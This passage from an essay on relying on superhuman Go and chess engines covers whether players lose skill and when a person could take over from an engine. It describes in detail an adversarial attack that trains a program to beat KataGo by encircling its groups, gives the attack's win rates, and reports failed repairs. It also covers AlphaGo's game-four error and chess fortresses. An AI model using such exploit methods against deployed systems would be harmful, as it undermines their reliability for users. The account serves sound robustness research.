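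The only hint of lost skill comes in the last two years, 2020 and 2021, when both the top players and the juniors became less accurate. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits and playing from home during the pandemic may have caused the drop. Their models did not classify it as a lasting shift, and two unusual years are too few to show that reliance on engines had begun to harm players' skill.

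### Learning from an engine and relying on one

All of these players could study with an engine at home for months, but in competition the rules required them to choose every move themselves, often with a title or a large prize at stake. This gave them regular practice at thinking alone and a strong reason to understand what the engine had shown them.

Secret engine use during games would have to be implausibly common to explain the better play in Go. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional used an engine in an online match and later confessed. Her moves in that match lost an average of 1.02 percentage points, compared with 2.35 in her other games. In the years after the first superhuman program became public, professionals' moves improved by about 0.76 points on average, more than half the improvement the engine made to her play. To produce that gain by cheating, players would have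 needed an engine for over half of their moves, mostly in face-to-face games.

People who delegate to a machine, like the operators at the Hoogovens steel mill, get no such practice. No group of professionals has let an engine choose their moves for years and then gone back to playing alone, so the game records can't show how much skill such people would lose, or how quickly. They do show that access to a superhuman program does not by itself make experts worse.

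Centaur players come closest to delegation, since many of them played both with engines and without. Their ratings in ordinary games before and after several years of centaur play might show some loss of skill. But players who were already losing interest in ordinary chess might have been more likely to become centaurs, and their loss of interest would have much the same effect on their ratings.

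An experiment could avoid this by deciding at random who gets help and testing everyone without it. In the 12-week training programme for chess-club students, some students could press a button to see a good move. Such a programme can test whether help on demand slows learning, but the students are still acquiring the skill. To find out whether experts lose a skill they already have, researchers would need established players willing to hand over most of their decisions for much longer than twelve weeks.

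## Case studies: engine errors that people could see

A person who still plays as well as ever should take over from the engine only if they would play the position better, which means the takeover loss must be negative. This is rare because engines are so much stronger than people, but they do misjudge some positions so badly that a club player could see the mistake.

An opponent can exploit an engine's mistake by steering the game towards it, but a person taking over from the engine has to notice the mistake while the position can still be saved, and then play well enough to save it.

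### Encircled groups in Go

An attack on KataGo exposed the best-documented error of this kind. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained a program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and could query that copy's network to predict its replies. The first adversary beat KataGo's network, which was playing without search, by inducing it to pass too early. The researchers added a rule against such passes and repeated the training, and the new adversary found a weakness in how KataGo judges groups of stones.

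The adversary first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside over many moves. If KataGo doesn't respond in time, the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

Wang and colleagues measure KataGo's search in *visits*, roughly the number of continuations it tries before each move. At 4,096 visits, where they estimate it is far stronger than the best human players, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

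Yet the adversary plays Go badly. It earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, over more than 2,300 games on a public server. Anyone a little stronger should score more than half against it, while KataGo scored about 0.03. Even a weak club player therefore has a takeover loss of about −0.5 or lower against this one opponent.

### When the engine's estimate fell

For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture, by which time the game was usually lost. Wang and colleagues took 50 games that the adversary had won and found the last move at which KataGo could still have won. On average, that move came about six moves before the capture when KataGo searched less, and about eight when it searched more. A person who waited for the estimate to drop would usually have taken over too late.

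A person watching the board would have had much longer to intervene. In one game the researchers analysed in detail, the adversary started the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the moves that would have saved it.

Beginners learn to judge whether a group under attack is safe by comparing the number of empty points next to it with the number next to the attacking stones. This is no harder when the group forms a ring than when it forms a line. KataGo's network has no such procedure. It learned to judge safety from games against itself, in which large rings are very rare. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that networks like this one struggle with groups that loop around and connect to themselves.

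More search helps with some of these positions. The researchers picked ten positions in which KataGo, playing at about 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win a game it went on to lose. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But a fully trained adversary sets deeper traps. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

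### Knowing what to look for

A program found this weakness, although a beginner could have seen the danger. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. People seldom saw such rings in ordinary games, so they had little reason to check how KataGo evaluated them.

People could use the pattern too. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo without a computer's help. This version was the strongest program available on the server. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that lead, a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

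By comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He began the deciding game with a 99% chance of winning and protected his lead by avoiding fights. There is no sign that he exploited a blind spot in the engine.

Pelrine's wins are strong evidence that a person can recognise and exploit this error, but weaker evidence that a person could take over from KataGo, because Pelrine built the trap and knew where it was. Someone taking over would have to notice a trap that the opponent was building while KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 99%.

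Checking one neural-network Go engine against another might not help, because both could easily give the same wrong answer. According to a comment on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, the neural-network Go programs of the time all badly misjudged the same final positions. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and other people have used the attack against several more programs.

### Attempted repairs

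Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small fraction of its training games from positions where the attack is under way. Networks trained this way learned to beat the original adversary, but the research project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the adversary could beat them again after it was trained further.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this repair and two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones.

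The table shows how often an attacker trained against each repaired engine won when the engine used 65,536 visits.

| Repair | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| Training from ring positions (KataGo's May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three attackers still won by capturing rings. The transformer's failure suggests that the convolutional design was not the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because an engine that only plays copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes.

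The repairs did make some attacks harder. Against the engine that had gone through nine rounds, a separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, the engine had to learn each variation of the attack almost from scratch. To people, the variations look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, so someone who understands one can generally deal with the next.

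A person watching only for rings would miss some of KataGo's other errors. Another attacker beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones in a line of play that depended on capturing one back, but the recapture was illegal because it would have repeated an earlier position.

### Current Go engines

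It is unclear whether the newest versions of KataGo still have the weakness. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes training that continued through 2025 to fix blind spots, and stronger KataGo networks came out in March and April 2026. KataGo has also adopted transformers, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they misread complicated fights less often. But the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and there seems to be no published attack on the 2026 networks.

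Neither greater strength in ordinary games nor the change of design is good evidence that the weakness has gone. The networks that lost to the adversary were already superhuman, and the earlier transformer was vulnerable too. A convincing test would train a new attacker against the current networks, because each repair looked successful until someone did that.

### AlphaGo's fourth game

AlphaGo lost its fourth game against Lee Sedol in March 2016 because of an error that nobody had trained a program to find. It held a strong position until Lee played move 78 in the middle of the board. AlphaGo had given that move an extremely low probability, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, so its search had probably spent little time on it.

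AlphaGo made a mistake on its next move, move 79. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, tweeted that its estimated chance of winning was still about 70% at that point and fell sharply only at move 87 (WGBH, *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer*, 2016). AlphaGo had made four moves, from 79 to 85, before this drop. It never recovered, and resigned after move 180.

Lee found the move during the game, without knowing of a specific weakness in advance, and commentators recognised how strong it was. To save the game for AlphaGo, a person would probably have had to take over at once and find a better reply at move 79. It is uncertain whether any professional could have found one in such a complicated position. By move 87, AlphaGo's position may already have been lost.

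The next game shows the opposite danger, which is taking over without good reason. In Hassabis's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a professional commentator says that AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game four. AlphaGo went on to win, and Hassabis writes that an early move which looked like a mistake might have been an effective new idea. Someone who had learned from game four to step in when AlphaGo seemed to go wrong might have done so here. Several of AlphaGo's moves in game two, which it won, also surprised experts, so surprise alone is a poor reason to take over.

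### Leko's refutation

In chess, the eighth game of the 2004 world championship match comes closer to a takeover, because Vladimir Kramnik was continuing from computer-checked preparation. His plan in the Marshall Gambit, a sharp line of the Ruy Lopez, was to sacrifice his queen and rely on a passed pawn to make up for it. Péter Leko found a flaw in the idea during the game and won in 32 moves, according to ChessBase's *Game 8* (2004). The pawn wasn't enough, and Leko's attack as Black was winning. ChessBase's *Kramnik-Leko* (2004) adds that Leko played the rest of the game accurately with only a few minutes left on his clock.

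Leko didn't know beforehand that the preparation was wrong, but he had a strong reason to look for a flaw, since he would probably lose if there wasn't one. The New York Sun's *Homework* describes Black's winning chances as too deep even for a computer to find. A member of Kramnik's team reportedly saw the winning move too, but only after Kramnik had played the last of his prepared moves.

Kramnik therefore took over from the computer in a lost position, where his skill hardly mattered. To avoid that position, he would have had to abandon the preparation earlier, while the computer's analysis still looked good and he had no particular reason to doubt it.

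This case is also a poor guide to modern engines, because in 2004 the best engines were only about as strong as the best players. A current engine would probably find the flaw quickly. The case is evidence that people can trust a checked line for too long, but it is weaker evidence that a grandmaster could refute Stockfish today.

### Blocked positions in chess

A blocked position can mislead an engine even when the engine makes no tactical mistake. If White's and Black's pawns stand head to head across the whole board, so that none can move or capture, an extra rook may be worth nothing to White, because it has no way through and can only move back and forth. Chess players call such a defence a *fortress*.

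Engines have scored positions like this as winning because of how they combine search with evaluation. The search tries one rook move after another, and at the end of every line White still has an extra rook. If the evaluation gives the rook close to its usual value, the engine scores every line, and therefore the original position, as good for White. Searching a few moves deeper doesn't help, because a draw under the fifty-move rule can be a hundred half-moves away, beyond the end of the search.

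A person can reason about the whole position instead. If no piece can cross the line of pawns and no pawn can move, it doesn't matter how many moves White makes. But people can get this wrong too, because White may be able to break through by giving up the rook for a bishop or a pawn. Before relying on a fortress, a player has to check every sacrifice that might open it.

Once the position is completely closed, recognising the error doesn't help White. Both the engine and a person would draw against a competent defender, so the takeover loss is about zero even though the evaluation is badly wrong. A person would need to take over earlier, while White can still choose between closing the position and keeping a line open.

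An engine playing Black might reject the moves that lead to a fortress because it scores the final position as lost, and play something else that loses more slowly. A person who took over then could head for the fortress and draw. Of the errors described here, this one probably offers the most realistic chance of a successful takeover, because the person needs one sound idea and the play afterwards can be simple.

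It is unclear how often a person would get this chance with current engines. Their neural networks may have learned to recognise many common fortresses. In the Stockfish project's tests, version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, but results from complete games are weak evidence about positions that seldom occur in them. There seems to be no published test of the latest versions on a large set of fortresses. To check a single position, a player can let the engine play both sides. If its score stays high for dozens of moves but the side it favours makes no progress, the advantage is probably not real.

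### Deciding when to take over

In the cases from actual games, people recognised engine errors and exploited them as opponents. No one took over from the engine and rescued its position. The opponent has the easier task. Pelrine could choose when to set the trap, and if one ring failed, he could try again if there was time to build another. Someone taking over cannot choose the position and may have only a few moves to act.

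The known cases are also a selected sample, because people seldom write about errors that everyone missed or about sound moves that looked wrong to a strong player. The cases therefore can't show how often people are right when they suspect an error.

If an engine rarely makes serious errors, even a good observer could be wrong most of the times they suspect one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engine makes a serious error in one position out of 1,000. A person notices 90% of these errors but also suspects an error in 2% of the other positions. In 1,000 positions, that person will on average be right about 0.9 suspected errors and wrong about roughly 20, so only about 4% of their suspicions will be correct.

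A person who knows what to look for can raise far fewer false alarms. If they react only to a familiar danger, such as an opponent closing in on a ring, they might raise a false alarm in just one sound position out of 10,000. If all the serious errors were of that kind and the person noticed 90% of them, about nine alarms in ten would be correct. But a person who watched only for rings would have missed the two-stone gift, AlphaGo's reply to move 78 and the flaw in Kramnik's queen sacrifice.
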